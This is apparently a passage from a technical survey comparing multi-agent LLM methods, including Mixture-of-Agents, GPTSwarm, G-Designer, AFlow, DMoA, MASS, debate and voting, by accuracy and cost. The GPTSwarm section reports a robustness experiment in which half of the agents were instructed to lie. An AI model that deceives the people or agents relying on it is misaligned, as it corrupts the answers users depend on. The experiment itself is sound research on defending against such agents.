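Mixture-of-Agents uses a simpler fixed graph without critics. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arrange models in layers:

1. Several models, called proposers, answer the question separately.
2. Each model in the next layer reads the question and all the answers from the layer before, then writes a new answer that combines them.
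3. After the last layer of proposers, one model, the aggregator, reads their answers and writes the final one.

The prompt warns the model that some answers may be biased or wrong and tells it not to simply copy them. Because the model writes the final answer instead of counting votes, the method also works for essays and advice.

Mixture-of-Agents resembles a debate, except that each model sees only the question and the latest set of answers, with no record of which answer was its own. With n proposers per layer and L layers in total, including the aggregator's, it takes n(L − 1) + 1 calls, compared with nL for a debate among n agents over L rounds. The table uses the earlier example of a 60-token question and 200-token answers, and doesn't count the instruction tokens.

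| | Calls | Longest input | Total input | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, three agents, three rounds | 9 | 1,260 | 5,940 | 1,800 |
| Mixture-of-Agents, three proposers, three layers | 7 | 660 | 2,820 | 1,400 |

At GPT-6 Astra's prices, this costs about 9.8 cents, compared with 15 cents for the debate and 9.5 cents for nine independent answers. However, the final answer can't begin until every earlier layer has finished, so the user has to wait.

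The default Mixture-of-Agents system in 2024 had six open models and three layers, and made 13 calls. Wang and colleagues tested it on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. After a correction for length, Mixture-of-Agents won 65.1% of the comparisons and GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, won 57.5%. These figures measure GPT-4's preferences, and the response it prefers isn't necessarily correct.

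The win rate depended heavily on the aggregator. With the same six proposers and only two layers, it was 61.3% when Qwen1.5-110B wrote the final answer and 41.5% when dbrx-instruct did. Having the aggregator write a new answer also worked much better than having it pick one of the proposals.

A smaller experiment on MATH measured accuracy directly. All six models served as proposers, and each row shows a different aggregator.

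| Aggregator | Alone | Two layers (7 calls) | Three layers (13 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-8x22B | 54.4% | 57.4% | 58.0% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 50.0% | 57.0% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 45.6% | 58.4% | 57.8% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 42.8% | 52.6% | 55.2% |
| dbrx-instruct | 31.4% | 45.6% | 52.2% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 28.2% | 53.4% | 55.6% |

Mixtral gained 27 points, but it was given answers from models that were much better at mathematics. The best team scored only four points more than the best single model, WizardLM. For the three strongest models, the third layer almost doubled the number of calls but changed accuracy by less than one point. The experiment didn't include a vote over the six original answers, so it doesn't show whether combining the solutions worked better than voting.

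### A probability for every edge

GPTSwarm replaces the hand-designed graph with a learned one. Each node is a single operation, such as a model call or a web search, and an agent is a small graph of these operations. GPTSwarm learns which connections to add between agents and keeps the connections inside each agent fixed.

Zhuge and colleagues count 36 potential edges among six one-node agents, which gives about 69 billion possible combinations, far too many to try. GPTSwarm instead gives each potential edge i a probability θᵢ and samples graphs. It goes through the edges one at a time, skips any that would create a loop, and includes each of the others with probability θᵢ.

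The aim is to find the probabilities that maximize the expected score of a sampled graph. Gradient methods normally find such values by following the slope of the score, but a model's text output has no usable slope with respect to an edge. GPTSwarm therefore uses REINFORCE, a method from 1992 that needs only the score of each sampled graph and the probability of having sampled it. If GPTSwarm samples M graphs G₁, …, G_M and graph Gⱼ scores uⱼ, the estimated gradient is

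(1/M) Σⱼ uⱼ ∇ log p(Gⱼ),

and the update is

θ ← θ + (α/M) Σⱼ uⱼ ∇ log p(Gⱼ),

where α is the learning rate and p(G) is the probability of sampling G. The update makes graphs with high scores more likely.

For edges that can't create a loop, p(G) is the product of θᵢ for each included edge and 1 − θᵢ for each omitted one. In their MMLU experiments, Zhuge and colleagues adjust the logit λᵢ = log(θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)) instead of θᵢ, because a logit can take any value while the probability stays between 0 and 1. The slope of log p(G) with respect to λᵢ is then 1 − θᵢ if the graph includes the edge and −θᵢ if it doesn't.

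### One update on a three-agent graph

Suppose agents A, B and C can be connected by three edges, A→B, A→C and B→C, and C gives the final answer. Each edge starts with a 50% chance of being included. GPTSwarm samples four graphs and runs each on a question, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

With scores of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a graph that fails would have no effect on the update. Subtracting a constant from every score fixes this without changing the gradient on average. In one experiment, Zhuge and colleagues subtracted 0.4, which would turn the scores into 0.6 and −0.4.

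| Graph | A→B | A→C | B→C | Answer | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | right | 0.6 |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | wrong | −0.4 |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | right | 0.6 |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | wrong | −0.4 |

At θ = 0.5, the slope is 0.5 for an included edge and −0.5 for an omitted one. The estimated gradients are

- A→B: [0.6(−0.5) − 0.4(0.5) + 0.6(−0.5) − 0.4(0.5)] / 4 = −0.25
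- A→C: [0.6(0.5) − 0.4(0.5) + 0.6(0.5) − 0.4(−0.5)] / 4 = 0.15
- B→C: [0.6(−0.5) − 0.4(0.5) + 0.6(0.5) − 0.4(0.5)] / 4 = −0.10

All three logits start at zero. With a learning rate of 1, they become −0.25, 0.15 and −0.10, so the probabilities become 43.8%, 53.7% and 47.5%. GPTSwarm then samples four new graphs with these probabilities and repeats the process.

The edge A→B loses the most because it appeared in both of the graphs that answered wrongly and in neither of the others. But A's message to B may not have contributed to the mistakes, since those questions might have been harder. One score for a whole graph is weak evidence about any single edge, and only many samples can average out such coincidences. In the MMLU experiments, GPTSwarm ran 200 updates with four graphs each, or 800 graph runs.

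Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms*, try to get more information from each run by measuring how strongly a node's output depends on the text it receives, and using this alongside the final score. On 52 questions from GAIA, a test for assistants that use tools, removing the evidence with high dependence scores lowered accuracy from 21.2% to 15.4%, a difference of only three questions. Removing the evidence with low scores didn't change accuracy. In a separate test, the same measure also helped them remove redundant nodes and save tokens.

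### What GPTSwarm's learned graphs gained

In the main MMLU experiment, Zhuge and colleagues put GPT-4-Turbo agents into teams that decided by majority vote, with half of the members instructed to lie. With three honest agents and three liars, GPTSwarm learned connections that brought accuracy back to about the level of one honest agent, but no higher. GPTSwarm scored 83.0%, one question out of 153 below DyLAN's 83.7%, while debate scored 57.5%. Training and testing cost about $7 for GPTSwarm and about $121 for DyLAN. The experiment shows that a learned graph can cheaply neutralize bad agents, but it does not show that one can improve a good team.

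A second MMLU test came closer to that aim. Seven honest agents with roles such as botanist, pilot and sommelier scored 2.1 points (±1.1) higher than the single agent, or about three more right answers on 153 questions.

The largest gain was on small crosswords. Zhuge and colleagues combined three existing types of agent, all using GPT-3.5-Turbo, and measured the share of words filled in correctly.

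| | Words correct |
|---|---|
| Best of the three agents working separately | 32.0% ± 4.2 |
| Initial random graphs | 46.5% ± 5.1 |
| Random graphs with as many edges as the learned ones | 51.0% ± 5.5 |
| Learned graphs | 57.5% ± 2.8 |
| Learned graphs with improved prompts | 66.8% ± 0.6 |

The third row matters most, because graphs with more edges also use more computation. Learned graphs scored 6.5 points higher than random ones of equal density, a difference of only about one standard error. Zhuge and colleagues also tested GPTSwarm's graphs on the same 20 crosswords they had used to learn them. A team could return several solutions, and the answer key was used to pick the best one for scoring, so these figures are closer to coverage than to accuracy. Adding worked examples to the prompts gave another 9.3 points, more than the 6.5 gained by learning the edges instead of choosing them at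 random.

GPTSwarm's GAIA scores come from a vote among seven copies of one agent, so they don't measure the effect of learned edges. On the easiest level, the seven copies scored 30.6%, compared with 25.7% for one copy, and took almost six times as long.

### A new graph for each question

GPTSwarm learns one set of edge probabilities for a type of task. *Adaptive Orchestration of Modular Generative Information Access Systems* (2025) criticizes this because the graph can't adapt to different questions. A simple sum may need only one agent, while a long proof may need several and a reviewer.

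G-Designer generates a graph for each question. According to *Waggle* (2026), which adapts several graph methods for its own tests, G-Designer represents the agents as nodes and adds a virtual node for the task. An encoder, a type of neural network, turns this graph into numbers that describe the agents and the task together. A decoder then determines which agents should exchange messages. The networks stay fixed after training, but a different question can produce a different graph because it changes their input. ARG-Designer selects the agents as well as their connections.

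AFlow represents the procedure as code instead of as a grid of edges. The code can call ready-made operations, such as writing or reviewing a draft, and a language model proposes changes to the code. AFlow uses Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a tree of the versions tried so far, picks a promising one to modify, tests the result and uses the score to decide where to search next. The model that proposes changes also receives a log of wrong answers paired with the correct ones. Code is more flexible than a graph, but it can fail in more ways. When Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran AFlow for *Multi-Agent Design*, some of its programs got stuck in endless loops, and two of their eight tests produced no score.

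*Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, DMoA, that chooses agents during the task rather than in advance. At every step, a small trained neural network, the router, gives each agent in a pool a weight based on a numerical summary of the latest responses and a memory of earlier steps. With N agents in the pool, those with a weight above 1/N run, up to a fixed maximum. For example, if five agents have weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the threshold is 0.20 and only the first two run.

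The router learns without being given correct answers. During training, every agent in the pool responds, and DMoA measures each agent's average uncertainty about the next token in its response. The router learns to prefer the least uncertain agents. This makes training easy, but it assumes that confident agents tend to be right, which the experiments on confidence and debate give reason to doubt.

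Wu and colleagues compared many designs using the same model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b. The last column is an average over nine tests, including the three shown.

| | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 80.5 | 87.2 | 73.3 | 74.2 |
| Self-consistency | 83.0 | 87.7 | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| Chain | 82.4 | 87.2 | 73.4 | 75.3 |
| Tree | 81.6 | 86.4 | 75.3 | 76.7 |
| Star | 79.6 | 85.3 | 76.3 | 76.0 |
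| Fully connected | 82.8 | 88.1 | 84.3 | 78.6 |
| Random graph | 83.2 | 88.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 82.7 | 88.5 | 82.5 | 77.7 |
| Debate | 83.3 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 80.1 |
| GPTSwarm | 83.8 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 81.5 |
| AFlow | 83.2 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 81.3 |
| G-Designer | 84.6 | 93.4 | 89.4 | 83.3 |
| DMoA | 91.4 | 98.9 | 95.6 | 89.4 |

The layout has much less effect on MMLU here than in MacNet. The five fixed graphs, from the chain to the random graph, differ by less than four points, and self-consistency does as well as the best of them. On HumanEval, the two dense graphs lead the three sparse ones by about eight points or more. As in MacNet, connecting agents at random does about as well as connecting all of them. Designs that learn or search for a structure do better than the fixed graphs on average, and G-Designer, which builds a graph for each question, scores 1.8 points higher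 than GPTSwarm.

DMoA's lead is harder to interpret because some of the single-model scores look too low. In the same study, GPT-5.2 scored 88.6% on GSM8K and Gemini 3 Pro scored 86.8%, but GPT-4 had already scored 88% in Li and colleagues' 2024 experiments. The prompts or the answer extraction may have lowered the single models' scores, as extraction lowered the vote's score in Choi and colleagues' debate experiments.

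Wu and colleagues also tested which parts of DMoA matter. When they used GPT-5.2 in place of the trained router to choose the agents, accuracy on MMLU fell from 91.4% to 85.6%, still higher than any competing method in the table. A good part of DMoA's advantage may therefore come from its pool of agents, whose members can use a calculator, Python and a search engine.

### Better prompts or better graphs

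Zhou and colleagues examined whether improving something other than the graph would help more. Their system, MASS, optimizes prompts and layouts in turn, so they could measure the gain after each stage. It builds teams from a few standard components, including voting on parallel answers, self-criticism, debate and running code.

1. MASS improves the prompt of a single agent by testing different instructions and worked examples. The examples come from the model's own correct answers.
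2. It improves the prompts in a small version of each block, such as two agents and a debater, and records how much the block helps.
3. It tests ten combinations of blocks, with at most ten agents, and keeps the best.
4. It improves all the prompts in the winning team together.

In the third stage, helpful blocks are more likely to enter the search. MASS divides a block's accuracy by that of the single agent to get a ratio I, and makes the block's probability proportional to exp(I / 0.05). A block that raises accuracy by 5% is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to enter as one that makes no difference.

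The next table shows average scores across eight tests of mathematics, reading and programming, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. The averages are calculated from the individual test scores and differ from the paper's printed averages by up to about half a point.

| | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with the original prompt | 63.5 | |
| After improving its prompt | 68.0 | 4.5 |
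| After improving each block and choosing the best | 74.2 | 6.2 |
| After searching for the best combination | 77.3 | 3.2 |
| After improving all the prompts together | 78.8 | 1.5 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that prompts are especially important. The table supports this, though it doesn't completely separate the effect of prompts from the effect of layout. The first and last stages change only prompts and add about six points. The search for a combination changes only the layout and adds about three. The largest gain comes from both better prompts and choosing the best small layout for each test.

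The comparison is cleaner on MATH, where MASS chose nine parallel agents and a vote, with no criticism or debate. Zhou and colleagues also tested an ordinary vote over nine answers, which scored 77.3%. The same layout scored 84.7% with the optimized prompts. On this test of 100 questions, better prompts added about seven points to a team with no edges between its agents.

Layout still mattered on other tasks. For three tests that require combining facts from long documents, MASS chose several parallel agents with one or two rounds of debate. For two of the three programming tests, it chose one agent that repeatedly ran its code and corrected it. But in a given setting, many blocks didn't help or made results worse. On HotpotQA, one of the document tests, for example, debate was the only block that improved on the single agent, by about three points.

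A bad prompt can also make a good layout score badly. When Zhou and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prompts written for Gemini, debate scored 0% on MBPP, a test of short programs, while a single call scored 67.5%. The likely cause is a mismatch between the prompts and the model, since a model that solves most of the problems in one call should solve at least some of them by debate. Anyone who compares graphs using one fixed prompt for each role may be measuring this kind of mismatch.

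Zhou and colleagues also ran GPTSwarm on two of their tests, with the large (Pro) and small (Flash) versions of Gemini 1.5.

| | MATH, Pro | HumanEval, Pro | MATH, Flash | HumanEval, Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 71.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 75.7% |
| Vote over nine answers | 77.3% | 86.0% | 69.3% | 77.7% |
| GPTSwarm | 76.0% | 85.0% | 61.0% | 73.0% |
| MASS | 84.7% | 91.7% | 81.0% | 84.7% |

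GPTSwarm never beat the vote, and with Flash it did worse than a single call on both tests. Zhou and colleagues found that learning the edges did more to make a fully connected graph sparse, and so less expensive to run, than to raise accuracy. This is consistent with AgentPrune's large savings on GPTSwarm, which came with little change in accuracy.

Using MASS to optimize a team for MATH with Flash took about 35 million tokens and cost $5.09. The finished team cost 0.14 cents per question, compared with 0.10 cents for the vote over nine answers. MASS also needs 50 to 100 questions with known answers for each test, whereas a vote needs none.

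## Teams against voting and best-of-N at equal cost

GPTSwarm did not beat a nine-answer vote, which raises the question of whether any team beats voting when both use the same resources. The answer depends partly on whether researchers count calls, tokens or seconds. All three are reasonable units, but the choice can triple the number of votes that a debate has to beat.

### One debate costs nine votes, or thirty

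In the earlier example, three agents debate for three rounds, the question is 60 tokens long and each answer is 200. The debate makes nine calls, the same number as a vote among nine independent answers. But it processes 7,740 tokens in total, and an independent answer takes 260, so a vote using the same number of tokens could include about 30 answers.

Processing time gives a figure much closer to the number of calls. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates this time from the number of arithmetic operations and the time it takes to load the model's weights from memory. A model reads its whole input at once but has to load its weights again for each token it writes. With the paper's figures for a 70-billion-parameter model, writing one token takes about as long as reading 12.5 tokens. The table applies this estimate and GPT-6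 Astra's prices to the example.

| Unit | One debate | One vote | Votes for the cost of one debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Estimated processing time | 0.40 seconds | 0.036 seconds | 11 |
| Price | 14.9 cents | 1.06 cents | 14 |
| All tokens | 7,740 | 260 | 30 |

Measurements on real models look similar. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared three-agent, three-round debates with votes over nine answers on 23 small open models. On average, the debates generated 1.06 times as many tokens as the votes, took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens in total. Nearly all the extra tokens came from agents reading one another's messages.

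The time a user waits is a separate measure from cost, because the rounds of a debate have to run in sequence. Huang and Caragea (2025), in *MADIAVE*, found that two rounds took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long as one, depending on the model.

Measuring cost in generated tokens can favour debate. On GPQA Diamond, Ferreira and colleagues found that debates typically generated 0.6 times as many tokens as nine votes. Many of the models were reasoning models, which generate many tokens when they answer from scratch but fewer when they are given other agents' answers.

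Huang and Caragea match methods by number of model calls because context length and the amount of reasoning vary too much between models to match tokens reliably. That is a fair practical reason, but matching calls ignores the extra text that agents read in a debate.

### How a few points can disappear into sampling error

A test uses a limited sample of questions, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. If a method answers a share p of n questions correctly, the usual 95% confidence interval is

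p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n).

At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is ±7.8 points for 100 questions and ±2.5 points for 1,000. Many debate papers report gains of three or four points on 100 questions.

Comparing two methods on the same questions is more precise, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If only the first method is right on b questions and only the second is right on c, the difference is (b − c) / n and its standard error is about

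√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

In the experiment by Hu and colleagues on 300 MuSiQue questions, debate with Llama corrected 47 of the vote's wrong answers and spoiled 37 of its right ones. The net gain was ten questions, or 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about three points. Debate might therefore be several points better than the vote or a few points worse. If the two methods kept disagreeing at these rates, distinguishing a gain of this size from chance would take nearly 1,000 questions.

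Running the same 100 questions several times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but the questions themselves may still happen to favor one method. A narrow margin of error calculated from three runs can therefore make a result look more certain than it is.

### The case against debate, 2023 to 2025

Du and colleagues had compared a debate of six model calls with a vote of three. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, corrected for this difference on GSM8K and found that debate was slightly better than a vote with the same number of agents but clearly worse than a vote with the same number of responses. They attributed debate's gains to having several answers to choose among, since the agents showed no special ability to correct one another.

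According to *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), Smit and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that debate did not reliably beat other ways of combining several answers. But they tested only medical questions, which left open whether debate did better elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a broader test of five debate methods, including those of Du and Liang and their colleagues, giving each method about six calls per question. They used nine tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming and four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. For each of the 36 combinations of test and model, they compared each debate method with a single call using chain-of-thought prompting. No debate method did significantly better than the single call in more than five of the 36 combinations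 (13.9%).

The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o-mini. Exchange-of-Thought, ChatEval and AgentVerse are debate methods that give their agents different roles. Self-consistency has no HumanEval score because the answers are programs.

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, plain prompt | 65.3 | 58.1 | 91.1 | 71.7 | 66.7 |
| One call, chain-of-thought | 80.7 | 62.8 | 93.6 | 72.9 | 78.1 |
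| Self-consistency | 82.1 | 66.3 | 95.7 | 74.0 | – |
| Du and colleagues' debate | 74.7 | 62.8 | 94.9 | 75.4 | 68.1 |
| Liang and colleagues' debate | 75.5 | 60.5 | 90.9 | 51.9 | 63.0 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 67.9 | 61.2 | 91.4 | 75.9 | 73.8 |
| ChatEval | 79.1 | 62.2 | 93.6 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
| AgentVerse | 80.4 | 62.1 | 92.7 | 64.5 | 85.6 |

Zhang and colleagues write that Du and colleagues' method did worse than chain-of-thought on all nine tests with this model, but in Zhang's table the method did better on GSM8K and MATH. Voting still beat Du's method on six of the seven tests where voting was possible.

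The first two rows suggest that part of the result comes from a difference in prompts. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of a single call on MMLU by 15 points. The debaters used their original prompts, which lacked this instruction, and they improved when Zhang and colleagues added it. The main comparison therefore reflects the difference in prompts as well as the effect of debating. Debates beat a single call with the plain prompt in 34 of 45 comparisons, and earlier papers had often used this weaker baseline, which helps explain why they found gains.

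### Twenty-three small models and nine votes

Ferreira and colleagues avoided this problem by using similar prompts for debates and votes. They also used newer models, with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. They chose small ones partly to leave the teams room for improvement. The table shows average accuracy over all 23 models.

| | One agent | Debate, nine calls | Vote, nine calls |
|---|---|---|---|
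| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.5% | 60.8% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.1% | 54.3% | 54.9% |

Debate clearly beat a single agent on every test except arithmetic, where most models were already near 100%. But it didn't clearly beat the vote on any test, and the vote was significantly ahead on CommonsenseQA.

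Results for individual models varied far more than these averages. On GSM8K, debate beat the vote by 15 points with Mistral-7B and lost by seven with Llama-3.2-3B, so testing only one of these models could have led to either conclusion. Averaging over 23 models makes the choice of model matter less, although most of the tests used the same 100 questions for every model.

In a separate experiment, ten teams of three different models debated for up to five rounds. Their average accuracy over the first four tests in the table was 84.6% after one round, when the agents had only voted, 87.2% after two, 87.4% after three, 87.5% after four and 87.0% after five. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange, although each later round required another three calls and gave the models more text to read. The second round also doubled the number of calls, so three more independent votes might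 have produced at least some of its 2.6-point gain.

Ferreira and colleagues then compared debates among 80 such mixed teams with votes over nine answers from the same three models. The debates averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%. The gap was small but fairly certain (confidence interval 0.5 to 1.6 points), and it was 0.9 points on a second set of questions. Using different models made the teams better than many of their members, but voting gave the same benefit without debate.

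### Where teams beat the vote

Wunderlich and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a larger model. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and tried 34 configurations of voting, debate, Mixture-of-Agents and self-refinement, a form of reflection. In the main experiment, every agent was a copy of the same model, and all methods used step-by-step prompting. The table shows the most accurate configuration of each type, at up to about 20 times the cost of one call.

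| | Configuration | Calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | chain-of-thought | 1 | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 answers | 10 | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 8 | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 16 | 71.4% |

Self-refinement scored lower than a single call. A much smaller Mixture-of-Agents, with three proposers and an aggregator, scored 70.1% with four calls, which is higher than the vote over ten answers. This suggests that combining a few solutions can be an efficient use of calls. The larger version used four times as many calls and scored 1.3 points higher.

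Each score has a confidence interval of about ±3 points, so the leads over voting (1.3 points for debate and 2.7 for Mixture-of-Agents) could be due to chance. A direct comparison would be more precise because the methods answered the same questions, but Wunderlich and colleagues don't report one. They also tried 15 versions of Mixture-of-Agents and 12 of debate but only three sizes of vote, and the best of 15 noisy scores tends to be more inflated than the best of three. However, neighbouring configurations show the same pattern, and Mixture-of-Agents also led on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. I would treat the result as moderate evidence for Mixture-of-Agents and weak evidence for debate.

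Wunderlich and colleagues also sorted the questions by difficulty. They had the model answer each one 20 times and called it easy if more than 75% of the answers were right and hard if fewer than 25% were.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 94.4% | 53.0% | 8.4% |
| 1–5 times the cost | 95.6% | 58.6% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 times | 95.4% | 60.4% | 14.7% |
| 10–15 times | 96.0% | 62.1% | 14.2% |
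| 15–20 times | 96.6% | 61.5% | 17.4% |

Extra computation more than doubled accuracy on the hard questions and hardly changed it on the easy ones. More than half of the improvement on hard and medium questions came with the first fivefold increase in cost. The table therefore gives good reason to use more computation on harder questions. But each row averages all the methods in its cost range, including voting, so the table can't show that a team is the best way to use that computation.

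Huang and Caragea found a smaller advantage on a different kind of task, in which agents used a product's photograph and title to choose a property such as its shape or material. On 1,610 such questions, GPT-4o scored 85.7% with one call and 86.7% with a vote over ten answers. Huang and Caragea report 87.9% for two agents debating over five rounds, which also takes ten calls. However, that figure combines the best round for each type of product, which can't be chosen without knowing the answers. Another of their tables gives 86.8% for the same two agents after five rounds, almost the same as the vote. After two rounds, or four calls, the agents scored 87.4%, which is 0.7 points (about 12 questions) above the vote with fewer than half as many calls.

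More elaborate debates may do better. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) adds a memory of past experience and an estimate of each agent's confidence. With three agents and three rounds, its average accuracy was higher than that of nine votes on all three models in the study. Both methods make the same number of calls per question, but that count excludes any work needed to build the memory, which voting doesn't need.

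Debate may also do better than averaging when the answer is a numerical estimate. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google estimate how many disks were in a jar, then exchange short messages until they agreed on a number. The average of a group's first estimates was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.8, and the number the group agreed on was wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The groups also improved their forecasts for the 2026 football World Cup, beating the average of independent forecasts on 31 of 44 events. In the jar task, letting the models see one another's numbers without talking helped less, so the conversation seems to have mattered.

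But groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion, and Google's model alone was more accurate than the mixed groups on both tasks. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues matched the number of judgements, for example 12 group answers with 36 individual ones, but not the cost. A group could exchange up to 30 messages after its three initial estimates, so an equal-cost average would have included many more individual estimates.

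### A strong judge and five drafts

To compare teams with best-of-N, Kaushal and Singh (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, had five small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each write a draft answer to 270 questions. In the baseline, the stronger GPT-4o read all five drafts and chose the best. The alternatives were three forms of deliberation:

- GPT-4o-mini ranked the drafts without knowing which model had written them.
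- GPT-4o-mini scored each draft on several criteria.
- Five agents each defended one draft in a debate, and GPT-4o picked the winner.

| | Win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o chooses the best draft | 82.5% | 6,400 |
| Ranking | 3.2% | 6,323 |
| Scoring | 0.6% | 8,346 |
| Debate | 13.8% | 15,884 |

The gap is very large, but GPT-4o both picked the baseline's answer as the best of five and judged which method won, so its verdicts largely repeated its earlier choice. Two of the alternatives used a weaker model to choose the answer, a disadvantage that has little to do with deliberation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge instead, it agreed with GPT-4o 68.4% of the time overall and 78.1% of the time when the baseline had won, which supports the direction of the result more than its size.

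The percentages are also hard to interpret. Kaushal and Singh say they compared each method with the baseline in pairs, but the four win rates add up to 100%, as they would if all four methods had competed for a single win on each question. If so, 82.5% and 13.8% are shares of a four-way comparison, not results of a head-to-head one.

Win rates differ from accuracy. Suppose two methods both answer 100 questions correctly, but a judge prefers the first method's wording on 80 of them. The first method has a win rate of 80% but is no more accurate. The questions in DeliberationBench have reference answers, so Kaushal and Singh could have measured accuracy, but they report only preferences.

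All three alternatives also return one of the original drafts, and their agents never revise an answer after reading the others, so the experiment compares ways to select a draft. The result is a good reason to try one strong judge before running a debate about the drafts, but a fuller test would also have included GPT-4o answering the questions alone.

### Why the studies disagree

Wunderlich and colleagues compare methods by estimated processing time, which gives little weight to reading. Counting tokens instead would make debate look less efficient, but it would not make voting more accurate. With the token counts from the earlier example, their debate among four agents would take slightly less processing time than ten votes but about twice as many tokens. That many tokens would allow only about 20 votes, and in their experiment a vote over 20 answers did no better than one over ten.

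Model strength explains some of the difference. Among Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams, those with three strong members did slightly better by debating than by voting (93.7% against 93.2%), while those with one middling and two weak members did worse by debating (80.8% against 83.7%). Stronger agents may be better at recognizing a good argument. But strength can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues got opposite results from two models of similar ability. Voting beat Du and colleagues' debate method on six of seven tests with GPT-4o-mini, and debate beat voting on six of seven with Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama result agrees with that of Wunderlich and colleagues, who used the same model. Some models may respond better to a debate prompt than others.

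A large enough difference in model strength matters more than the choice between a team and a vote. No team or vote that Wunderlich and colleagues built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 53% on MMLU-Pro, while a single call to the 70-billion-parameter version scored 64.3%. Some of those teams used more computation than the single call.

Harder questions don't consistently favour teams either. Ferreira and colleagues added MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond because their first tests might have been too easy to show a benefit from debate, but the vote matched or beat debate on both. Its two-point lead on MMLU-Pro is uncertain because almost half of it comes from one model, Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 17% in debate and 37% in the vote.

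Extra rounds can make debate look worse when it is compared with voting at an equal number of calls. Wunderlich and colleagues got their best debate results with two rounds, and Huang and Caragea also recommend two. Three agents debating for three rounds make nine calls, so the debate is compared with a vote over nine answers, even though the last three calls add almost nothing. Two rounds would take six calls, and a vote over six answers is slightly easier to beat than a vote over nine.

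Some differences come from how programs run and score the models. Wunderlich and colleagues' program asks for a final choice and takes the option the model gives the highest probability, so every method returns a valid answer. In most other studies, the program searches the model's text for an answer. This is riskier because debaters often quote one another before they conclude, so a program that takes the first answer it finds may score an agent on another agent's answer. Ferreira and colleagues took the last answer instead. Even so, a single Llama-3.2-3B agent scored 17% on MMLU, which is below chance, so part of the improvement to 49% in debate and 45% in the vote probably came from answers that were easier for the program to find.

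Limits on text length can also create a false difference between debate and voting, in favor of either one. In Ferreira and colleagues' first runs, some debates grew too long for the model's context, and agents returned empty answers that counted as wrong. Debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points before they fixed this and by less than 0.1 afterwards. On GPQA Diamond, a different limit stopped eight reasoning models after 4,096 thinking tokens. This hurt the vote more, because agents in a debate could use one another's answers to finish sooner. Debate led by 3.2 points under this limit, but the vote led by 0.6 after Ferreira and colleagues raised it to 40,960 tokens.

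## Teams against one model that thinks for longer

A reasoning model can use extra computation to think for longer instead of producing more answers or messages. A budget of 3,000 thinking tokens could give three agents 1,000 each, or one agent all 3,000 for a single line of thought. Reasoning models changed the comparison between teams and single models because one reasoning model already does much of what teams are designed to do, such as breaking a problem into steps, trying alternatives and checking the result.

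### One worked example matched a discussion in 2024

Before models had a setting for thinking effort, a better prompt was the simplest way to improve a single call. In *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 with and without a worked example in the prompt, on 100 common-sense questions, 100 GSM8K problems and 460 logic puzzles. In CMD, their own design, six agents talk in groups and then vote. The table shows averages over the three tests.

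| | No example | One worked example |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.4% | 75.6% |
| Debate, three agents | 71.7% | 73.9% |
| CMD, six agents | 70.8% | 74.5% |

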